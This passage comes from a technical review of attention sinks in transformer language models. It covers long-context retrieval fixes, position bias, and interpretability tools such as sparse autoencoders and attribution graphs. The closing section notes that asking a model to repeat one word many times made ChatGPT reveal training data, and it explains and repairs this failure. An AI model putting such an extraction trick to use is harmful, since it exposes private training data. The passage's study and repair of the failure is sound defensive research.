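Suppose that a matching token scores $\Delta$ above each of $N$ irrelevant tokens. Its attention weight divided by their combined weight is

$$\frac{A_{\text{match}}}{A_{\text{irrelevant}}} = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{N}$$

As the gate identity implies, the sink logit cancels out of this ratio, even if it rises with length.

Scaled softmax, or SSMax, instead multiplies all scores by $a \ln N$, where $a$ is a learned number. The ratio then becomes

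$$\frac{e^{a \Delta \ln N}}{N} = N^{a\Delta - 1}$$

If $a\Delta$ is greater than 1, the match's share of the non-sink attention increases as the input grows. In the earlier example, that share fell to 2% at a million tokens. If $a$ is 0.109, SSMax leaves the scores unchanged at 10,000 tokens, but at a million tokens it raises the match's score from 10 to 15 and its share to 77%.

Gollapudi and colleagues compared these changes in BlockSearch. They also tried a shortlist, in which later layers use only the 256 documents with the highest attention scores at layer 16. The last row shows a conventional retriever, built from the same base model, that compares a vector for the question with a vector for each document. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

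| Method | MS MARCO, 5,000 documents | MS MARCO, 10,000 documents | HotpotQA, 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Explicit sink logit | 21.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| SSMax | 33.8 | 16.5 | 56.8 |
| Shortlist | 38.2 | 18.8 | 78.5 |
| Conventional retriever | 38.5 | 20.2 | 79.5 |

The paper's text gives 17.8% instead of 16.5% for SSMax on MS MARCO. The difference is about five questions out of 400 and does not affect the conclusion.

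Most of the small gain from the explicit sink logit must come from what the rest of the model learned, rather than from the threshold itself. The researchers used the threshold during training and switched it off for the test, and switching it on raised the score only from 2.5% to 2.8%. On LIMIT, a retrieval test unlike the training data, the model trained with the threshold did worse than the unchanged one, scoring 25% compared with 35% on the smallest set, which has 46 documents.

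SSMax also falls short of the ideal calculation. Going from 500 to 10,000 documents raised the highest score in the right document by 7.1 but raised the log-sum-exp of the other documents' scores by 12.6. The right document still received only 2% of the attention in the retrieval heads, compared with 0.2% in the unchanged model. In practice, irrelevant documents do not all have the same score, and SSMax also amplifies the strongest wrong matches.

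The shortlist removes irrelevant tokens from the softmax and returns the number of documents to 256, the number used in training. Its success therefore supports the view that competition from other documents causes the failure. It does not show whether the shortlist helps because fewer documents compete, because their number matches training, or both.

Within a head, removing the sink would enlarge the contributions of the right sentence and of everything else by the same factor, so the ratio above would not change. Each head has its own softmax, so one head's attention to the sink takes none away from other heads. Some descriptions of sinks are therefore misleading when they treat attention as a limited supply. Rizwan and colleagues, for example, argue that attention on the first token is lost to the sentence the user cares about, and that the loss matters more at a million tokens.

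### Gated attention on the RULER benchmark

Qiu and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that removing sinks helps with long inputs. At 128,000 tokens, their model with gated attention scored 58.8 on RULER, while the ordinary model scored 31.7.

To reach this length, they first changed the rotary encoding and trained the models on another 80 billion tokens in sequences of 32,000. Then, without further training, they applied YaRN, a method that stretches the rotary encoding to cover longer inputs. The table shows the scores before and after YaRN.

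| Input length | Ordinary, before | Gated, before | Ordinary, after | Gated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 8,000 | 85.9 | 87.1 | 71.5 | 80.0 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 61.2 | 76.7 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before YaRN, the two models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens. YaRN alone cut the ordinary model's score at that length by more than half. After YaRN, the gap between the models falls from 35 points at 32,000 tokens to 27 points at 128,000. The experiment mainly shows that the ordinary model performs badly after a change in position encoding. Qiu and colleagues similarly conclude from the scores before YaRN that sinks may do no harm within the length a model was trained on.

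They suggest that the ordinary model uses its sinks to adjust how attention is distributed, and that the sinks cannot adapt to the new encoding without training, though they acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation. The experiment by Kiya and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this suggestion, since rotating the first token's key to a random later position hardly changed the sink rate in most models. However, YaRN changes the encoding of every token, which could disturb the balance between the sink and the other tokens in a way that moving one key does not.

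The gate's other effects, such as added non-linearity, smaller massive activations and more stable training, could also make a model more tolerant of a new encoding. The gate may also reduce how much irrelevant text the model mixes in, because it can close even when many weak attention scores add up.

Qiu and colleagues also trained other gates, some of which improve predictions or shrink massive activations while leaving much of the sink in place. Testing models with these gates could help separate these explanations. If they also tolerated YaRN, the sink would be an unlikely cause of the ordinary model's drop, but the RULER comparison includes only the ordinary model and one gated model.

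*Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) does not independently confirm the result, because its scores for ordinary and gated attention match those of Qiu and colleagues, after rounding, at every length. Its table also uses scores from before YaRN was applied for lengths up to 32,000 tokens, and scores from afterward for 64,000 and 128,000. Most of the ordinary model's drop already occurs at 32,000 tokens once YaRN is applied, but the table makes it look as if going beyond 32,000 tokens causes the drop. The paper's design, which adds sparse attention to the gate, scored 62.2 at 128,000 tokens, only slightly more than the gate alone.

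### Whether a sink narrows queries and keys

Fu and colleagues propose a reason why a sink on the first token could harm retrieval. For a head to attend to the first token by default, its queries must point towards that token's key, and the other keys must point away from it. In their view, this leaves queries and keys less room to vary, so the softmax separates candidate tokens less precisely. An explicit sink logit or a gate would remove the constraint.

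The evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots from principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which vectors vary most. In models with an ordinary sink, the queries and the first token's key lie on one side and the other keys lie on the opposite side. In models with an explicit sink logit or a gate, the vectors are more spread out.

Such a plot can't show how much room remains in the other directions. Let $u$ be the direction of the sink's key, and write a query as $q = a u + r$, where $r$ is at right angles to $u$. The difference between its scores for two other tokens is proportional to

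$$q \cdot (k_j - k_m) = a\, u \cdot (k_j - k_m) + r \cdot (k_j - k_m)$$

If the two keys have the same component along $u$, the first term is zero and the sink doesn't affect how well the head tells them apart. A head with 128 dimensions would still have 127 for telling keys apart. The plot would still look strongly polarised, because the large gap between the sink and the other tokens dominates the variation.

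The constraint could matter more if query length is limited. Suppose a model normalises its queries, and a query must have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the sink's key. The part of the query perpendicular to that key then has 0.6 of the full length, so differences between the scores of other tokens shrink by 40%. The head could compensate with longer keys unless the model normalises those too. The proposal is therefore plausible for some designs, but Fu and colleagues' plots do not measure this loss.

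Their samples also contain only 2,000 tokens, and the models they compare differ in training data, size and architecture as well as in their sinks. A better test would compare models that differ only in the sink. It would measure how far the right token's score exceeds its competitors' scores and check whether a smaller margin leads to more retrieval errors.

### Facts in the middle of the input

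Language models often use facts at the beginning or end of an input better than facts in the middle. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) credits Liu and colleagues with observing this "lost in the middle" effect. The paper lists sinks as one contributing factor, along with a general bias in attention towards both ends and the behaviour of early layers. The preference for the beginning differs from a sink because it concerns facts that the model uses.

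Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, show that the effect can arise without any special role for the sink. They represent each layer as a mixture of what a token keeps through the residual stream and what it receives from other tokens, and multiply these mixtures over all $L$ layers:

$$R^{(l)} = (1 - \lambda_l)\, I + \lambda_l A^{(l)}, \qquad P = R^{(L)} \cdots R^{(1)}$$

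Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $A^{(l)}$ describes how attention moves information between tokens, and $\lambda_l$ is the weight of attention in the layer. The last row of $P$ gives the influence of each input token on the next prediction.

In an example with three tokens and two layers, every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, so no head is biased toward the first token. Without the residual stream ($\lambda = 1$), the tokens' influences on the last position are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. The first token has the most influence because it reaches the last position along the most paths. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the influences are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, so the middle token has the least.

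An earlier theory, in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), left out the residual stream and predicted that all influence would end up on the first token as depth increases. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) points out that this doesn't match the observed advantage at both ends of the input. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ separately for each layer and compared the results with measured influence in 30 combinations of models and datasets. Their average error was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the earlier theory.

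For models with rotary encoding, $A^{(l)}$ also depends on the value and output matrices, so attention on a sink with a near-zero value vector should contribute little to it. However, $A^{(l)}$ is estimated from trained models that may contain sinks, so the results do not rule out a contribution from sinks.

The causal mask may produce both sinks and a bias toward early tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* reports sinks on the first token in two-layer attention networks with a causal mask, even when the training data had no position bias. A model can therefore have a sink and favour early facts without one causing the other.

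In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) disrupted attention sinks to look for a causal link. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2-1B from scratch to recall lists of 64 words. One task was to repeat the whole list, and another was to repeat only its last one to seven words. Models that learned both tasks together recalled the beginning and end of the list best, though Llama recalled almost everything and showed this pattern mainly in the order of its answers.

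The researchers then disrupted every attention layer in which a head gave the first token more than 0.8 of its attention. In the GPT-2 models, the advantage for words at the beginning of the list disappeared, and recall fell across the whole list. Performance did not change significantly when the task was to recall only the last few words. They conclude that sinks help produce the early advantage and support recall over the whole input.

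The intervention was too broad to establish this because it affected entire layers, including heads that had no sink and may have been retrieving words. Recalling 64 words is also harder than recalling up to seven, so any damage to the model is likely to show first in the 64-word task. In a narrower and more informative test in the appendix, disrupting attention at an ordinary position harmed recall only near that position, while disrupting it at the first position harmed recall everywhere. This fits the off-switch account, since heads without a sink would add unwanted output at every step.

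Their comparison with other architectures shows that a model can favour early words without an attention sink. A recurrent network, which processes the list one word at a time, also recalled the beginning of the list best, but T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, did not show this pattern.

The early advantage also changes with input length in a way that a sink alone does not explain. According to *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), the drop in accuracy for facts in the middle is clearest when the input fills up to half of a model's context window. In longer inputs, the advantage of early facts fades, and accuracy depends mainly on how close a fact is to the end. Yet the sink can still be strong in a full window. In Llama-2-7B, with its 4,096-token window, Xiao and colleagues found that more than half of the last token's attention often went to the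 first token in all but the first two layers. These results come from different experiments, so a direct test would need to measure sinks and recall by position in the same model. Rizwan and colleagues did this, but only in tiny models whose results varied too much to settle the question.

### Sinks at a million tokens

No study discussed here measures sink mass or sink rate in a released model on a million-token input, and Rizwan and colleagues say that nobody has done so. They wrote a test protocol for Kimi K3, which has a one-million-token window, but they have not yet run the test. Only 24 of the model's 93 layers use softmax attention, and those layers are gated. Under the protocol, the sink counts as fixed if the sink mass stays below 0.05 at every length, and as not fixed if it exceeds 0.20 at any length.

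The drop in first-token attention comes from models trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, before any extension to longer inputs. The RULER scores of Qiu and colleagues reach 128,000 tokens, a figure that has been wrongly attributed to the existing sink measurements.

With Oskin's method, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B retrieved a single planted code from histories of up to a million tokens in at least 99 of 100 cases. The sink measurements, however, come from 2,048-token windows in Mistral-7B, where sinks received 60% of all attention. That figure uses a broad definition of sinks that includes the first 64 positions, all line breaks and any token with more than 5% of the window's attention. Even with a million tokens stored, each query attends to only about 25,000 of them, which avoids most of the dilution that would occur with full attention.

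The closest measurement comes from BlockSearch, in which six of the 16 heads in layer 19 still acted as sink heads with 10,000 documents, or about 950,000 tokens. But BlockSearch is a small research model with a separate sink for every document. In an ordinary model, a single first token would have to compete with all the others. If its sink logit did not grow enough as the input got longer, the sink mass would fall and idle heads would begin to pass on irrelevant text. A low sink mass at a million tokens could therefore mean either that the model no longer needs a sink or that its sink has stopped working. To tell which, researchers would also have to measure the size of the heads' outputs when nothing in the text is relevant.

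## How much interpretability methods explain

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network computes its output. A good explanation of attention sinks would predict where a sink will form and hold across architectures. It would also let researchers change a sink without side effects and show why a head is inactive on one input and active on another. No current method provides all of this, though several provide part of it.

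### What attention maps leave out

An attention map displays a head's attention weights. It makes a sink easy to spot but shows little about how much each token contributes to the head's output. Suppose a head gives BOS a weight of 0.9 and a noun a weight of 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.05 and 1. BOS then adds a vector of length 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 to the output, while the noun adds one of length 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which is more than twice as long even though the noun gets a ninth of the attention BOS does.

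This measure comes from Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They multiply each weight by the length of the value after the head's output matrix:

$$\lVert A_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)\, W_O$$

They applied it to BERT, using the Wikipedia passages from the study by Clark and colleagues. Separators and punctuation had large attention weights but contributed little. For separators, the weight and the length of $f(x)$ tended to cancel out, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This was early support for the idea that attending to a separator is a no-op.

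Attention maps also don't show that BERT reduces the influence of common words, because it does this through shorter transformed vectors rather than lower attention weights. Rarer words had longer transformed vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but a word's average attention weight had almost no relation to its frequency (0.06).

The length of a contribution doesn't fully measure its effect, because two long contributions can cancel out, and a third may point in a direction that later layers don't use. Length can show that a head is putting its attention on a sink while adding little to the output, but it doesn't explain why.

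### Removing the sinks from an image

A misleading map matters most when other software relies on it, for example to crop the part of an image that a model attended to. Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to clean such maps in vision-language models, and first tested which property of an image token best identifies a sink. The table shows how often, in percent, a sink scores higher than another image token in the seven models with clear visual sinks, so 50 is chance.

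| Property | Average | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Long hidden state | 80.1 | 25.0 |
| Short value vector | 72.0 | 8.0 |
| Short key vector | 77.4 | 49.0 |
| Key points the same way as the text sink's key | 99.9 | 99.0 |

Only the direction of the key identified sinks in every model. Zhang and colleagues subtract the average image key before comparing directions. Predicting sinks this way is less impressive because the key directly determines the attention score. The test identifies a sink in the same step that forms it, and it doesn't explain how the token got that key.

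*Mitigating Attention Sinks* goes one step further back.

*Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) changed hidden states in a speech recognition model. Rotating an ordinary token's hidden state towards that of the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token turned it into an attention sink with massive activations. Rotating the hidden states of two sink tokens towards their nearest ordinary neighbours removed the sinks and the massive activations.

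Zhang and colleagues removed visual sinks by editing only their keys. If $u$ is the direction of the text sink's key, each sink's key $k_j$ becomes

$$k_j - \left(k_j \cdot u - \text{median}_{m}\,(k_m \cdot u)\right) u$$

where the median covers all image tokens. The edited key is then no closer to the text sink's key than a typical image key. The table shows the effect on questions about small details in large images, in percent.

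| Model | Question's attention on the text sink | Top image token lies on the right object | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57 → 67 | 0 → 47 | 73 → 73 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54 → 68 | 0 → 41 | 73 → 73 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44 → 65 | 0 → 72 | 71 → 68 |
| Pixtral-12B | 40 → 51 | 0 → 16 | 50 → 50 |

The maps changed greatly, but the answers barely changed. The visual sinks had received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output.

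Zhang and colleagues conclude that visual sinks "borrow" their attention from the text sink. This result is partly arithmetic. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the text sink, 0.3 to a visual sink and 0.1 to everything else, removing the visual sink scales the other weights up by the same factor, to 0.86 and 0.14. Most of the freed attention goes to the text sink because it already had the most. The model's answers barely changed, which is stronger evidence that the two sinks do the same job.

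The edit does not work everywhere. Most layers of Gemma-4 have a sliding window, and the question is often too far from the text sink to attend to it. Image tokens act as sinks instead in those layers, but their value vectors have ordinary lengths and dominate the layer's attention output. Removing them changed the model's predictions without cleaning the map. In two smaller models with weak visual sinks, the edit reduced accuracy by up to seven percentage points, but leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited prevented this.

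Cleaned attention maps can help a model locate relevant objects in an image. When a model became uncertain, Zhang and colleagues had it crop the most-attended region and process that region again. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the relevant object in 78% of cases with the original map and 10% with the cleaned one. Across 28 combinations of models and tests, this step raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with the original map and 4.1 with the cleaned one.

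### Predicting a sink from earlier layers

In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) looked for signs of a sink in the layers before it appears. They define a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half of the heads give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. Sinks often form at a typical depth, so a method could seem to predict them when it only detects which layer it is applied to. They therefore compared different prompts at the same layer of the same model.

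Their predictors use the singular values of the hidden states, which measure how the variation between tokens is spread over different directions. They scored predictions by average precision, where 1 means that every prompt with an imminent sink ranks above all the others. For sinks one layer away, current attention alone scored 0.857, and adding the singular values raised this to 0.913. When they ranked prompts only against others from the same model and layer, the singular values added 0.107 for sinks forming within two layers and 0.053 within three, but nothing within four.

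In one test on Qwen3, massive activations did not explain why the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40, since they appeared at layer 6 in both groups. A detector based on massive activations would have been three layers late for the first group. It could also miss sinks in the models that Sun and colleagues trained without massive activations.

To test for a causal effect, Yang and Song subtracted the average hidden state and changed only the singular values $\sigma$ of the remainder:

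$$\tilde{H} = U\, \text{diag}(\sigma)\, V^\top, \qquad \log \sigma' = \log \sigma + \eta\, d$$

The direction $d$ comes from differences between natural hidden states, and $\eta$ sets the size of the edit. The edit came after the layer had computed its attention, so it could affect only later layers. The difference in later sink strength between edits in opposite directions along $d$ was −0.008 in Qwen2.5, −0.015 in GLM-Z1 and +0.056 in GPT-OSS. These differences were larger than most differences from random edits of the same size, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.05.

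The edits show that this part of the hidden state matters, but they offer little control because the effects are small and the learned direction strengthens the sink in GPT-OSS but weakens it in the other two models. Yang and Song also warn that larger edits can disturb other functions.

The predictions also cover only the layer at which the first token becomes a sink, not which token will become one. In Llama and Gemma, the sink appears so early that there are few or no earlier layers to measure. In Qwen3, with 256-token inputs, the sink formed at the same layer for 499 of 500 prompts, so knowing the model was enough to predict the layer. The circuits traced in Llama and Qwen are more useful for predicting which tokens become sinks, because tracing them revealed the direction that triggers amplification.

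### How sparse autoencoders handle massive activations

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of learned directions, called features, using only a few for each token. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept. They often judge a dictionary by how much of the variance in the hidden states it explains, and a feature by how much removing it worsens the model's predictions.

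Massive activations distort both measures, according to Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the middle layers of ten models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. A dictionary can reproduce this direction almost perfectly and still do badly on everything else. If $w_1$ is the direction's share of the variance, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

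With $w_1 = 0.97$, as in GPT-2, the error outside the direction is about 33 times the overall figure. In Qwen2.5-7B, a dictionary explained 99.96% of all variance but left 33% of the variance outside the direction unexplained.

The features that seem most important are also unreliable. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries several times with different random seeds. In the models where the problem was clearest, only a few of the 50 most important features reappeared in another run, fewer than for 50 features chosen at random.

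A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose that the dominant direction is the first axis and a token's state is (1000, 0). One feature along (1, 0) can represent it, but so can the features (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a strength of 833, because their second entries cancel out. Many other pairs work equally well, so different training runs can learn different pairs. Removing one feature of the pair leaves (500, 667) or (500, −667), which has a large error along the second axis, where the original state was zero. The feature then looks important because removing it breaks the cancellation. In four models, removing only the parts of features outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole features.

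Ignoring the first token solves the problem in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share remained at 99.7%, possibly because that model tends to use the second token as its sink.

Delisle and Tan's main remedy removes the dominant direction before training the dictionary and adds it back afterwards. This raised the share of the top 50 features that reappeared in another run from 8% to 92% in the middle of Pythia-1.4B. Researchers using an existing dictionary can instead exclude features aligned with that direction from the ranking. Some released dictionaries avoid much of the problem in other ways. OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 rescale each token's hidden state first, and Qwen Scope's training left out hidden states with extremely large norms.

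These remedies describe the text's content better, but they do not explain the sink. The main remedy routes the dominant direction around the dictionary, so the dictionary does not describe it. Leaving out extreme states removes many of the tokens that an explanation of sinks would need to cover.

### Why attribution graphs miss resting heads

An attribution graph traces how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* builds such graphs by replacing a model's feed-forward blocks with more interpretable components. The graphs treat the attention weights as fixed, so they can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why a head attended where it did.

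Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. They write the hidden states of the query and key tokens as sums of features $f_a$ and $f_b$ with strengths $x_a$ and $y_b$. Apart from scaling, biases and reconstruction errors, the attention score is then

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{a} \sum_{b} x_a\, y_b\, (W_Q f_a) \cdot (W_K f_b)$$

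Each term is the amount one pair of features adds to the score. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the method showed that heads completing the name "Aunt Sally" match features for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed that feature on the key side, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

However, a single score cannot explain why a head is inactive, because the implicit gate depends on the difference between the sink logit and the log-sum-exp of all other scores. In the earlier example with a sink logit of 7, the breakdown of that score would be the same with or without a matching token, even though only a match turns the head on. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly explain competition between tokens. It provides the scores for all positions, but researchers still have to find the important ones by hand.

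Unstable features could add to the difficulty. If a dictionary represents a massive activation with dozens of arbitrary features, the breakdown of the sink logit may change from one dictionary to another, even though the logit stays the same.

Newer methods treat attention more fully. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the attention weight, including the competition in the softmax. It found that the circuit for a simple task, identifying the right name in a sentence, changed with the structure of the prompt. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include separate components for attention.

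An explanation for one input may not reveal a head's general rule. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Feature attributions suggested it did so for all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested every year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither its attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this limit.

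### Explicit sinks in weight-sparse models

Another approach is to train models that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and forced most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They gave some models an explicit sink logit in each attention head because this produced cleaner attention circuits without affecting the loss much. The circuits are probably cleaner because one learned number replaces the chain of components needed to turn a token into a sink.

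One of these models uses the sink to determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An early head attends evenly to all tokens and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A later head uses this average as its query. In a flat list, the resulting scores are far below the sink logit, so the head stays off. In a nested list, they are far above it, and the head adds a signal for two closing brackets. This is an unusually complete explanation of why a head is active on some inputs but not others.

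It also predicted errors. The average depends on text length as well as nesting. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment had the opposite effect and made the model close a flat list twice. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

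This level of detail comes from sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match the most capable models. The circuit also doesn't show how an ordinary model makes a token into a sink, because the explicit sink was part of the design.

Further training can make an existing model's attention sparse. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), this training reduced GPT-2's attention on BOS to about zero from layer 5 onwards, and fewer heads were enough to account for copying. The sparse model's circuits are easier to trace, but they may differ from those of the original model.

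### Explaining and repairing the repeated-token failure

When a user asks a language model to repeat one word many times, the model may start writing unrelated text. Researchers described this failure in 2023 and showed that it could make ChatGPT reveal training data. Yona and colleagues later explained it through the circuit that forms the attention sink.

A long run of one word resembles a first token, as described earlier, and they prove that the difference disappears as the run grows. Suppose that BOS precedes $n$ copies of a word and that its score is higher than theirs by $\Delta$. The attention on BOS is then

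$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n}$$

With $\Delta = 4$, BOS receives 35% of the attention after 100 copies, 5% after 1,000 and 1% after 4,000. The rest of the attention goes to the copies, so the neurons that normally amplify the first token begin to amplify the copies too. This happened after about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral and 4,000 in Llama 3.

The copies then attract about as much attention as an ordinary sink. The gate identity suggests why this could disrupt the model. A thousand additional sinks with the same score as BOS would raise the combined sink logit by 6.9, so heads that should attend to the user's instruction might stay off. But Yona and colleagues did not measure the gates.

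In Llama 2, the repair by Yona and colleagues changes only neuron 7890, one of the neurons that amplify the first token. It records the neuron's value at the second token, where the value is normally low, and uses it for every later token. This prevents the copies from becoming sinks while still allowing the first token to become one. The repaired models repeated the word correctly in the examples shown, but the researchers do not give a success rate. The table shows how similar repairs changed scores on five ordinary benchmarks, in percentage points.

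| Benchmark | LLaMA-1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That seems fair for Llama 2, but all five of Mistral's scores fell slightly. The repair should also prevent a full stop or line break from becoming a sink through the same neuron, and short benchmarks may not show the harm from losing those sinks.

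Filtering out repetitions is not a sufficient defence, because the model can also treat some mixtures of different words as first tokens. The explanation is also incomplete. Some words, such as "dust", do not become sinks in Llama 2 however often they recur, and Yona and colleagues could not explain why the disrupted models sometimes reproduce their training data.
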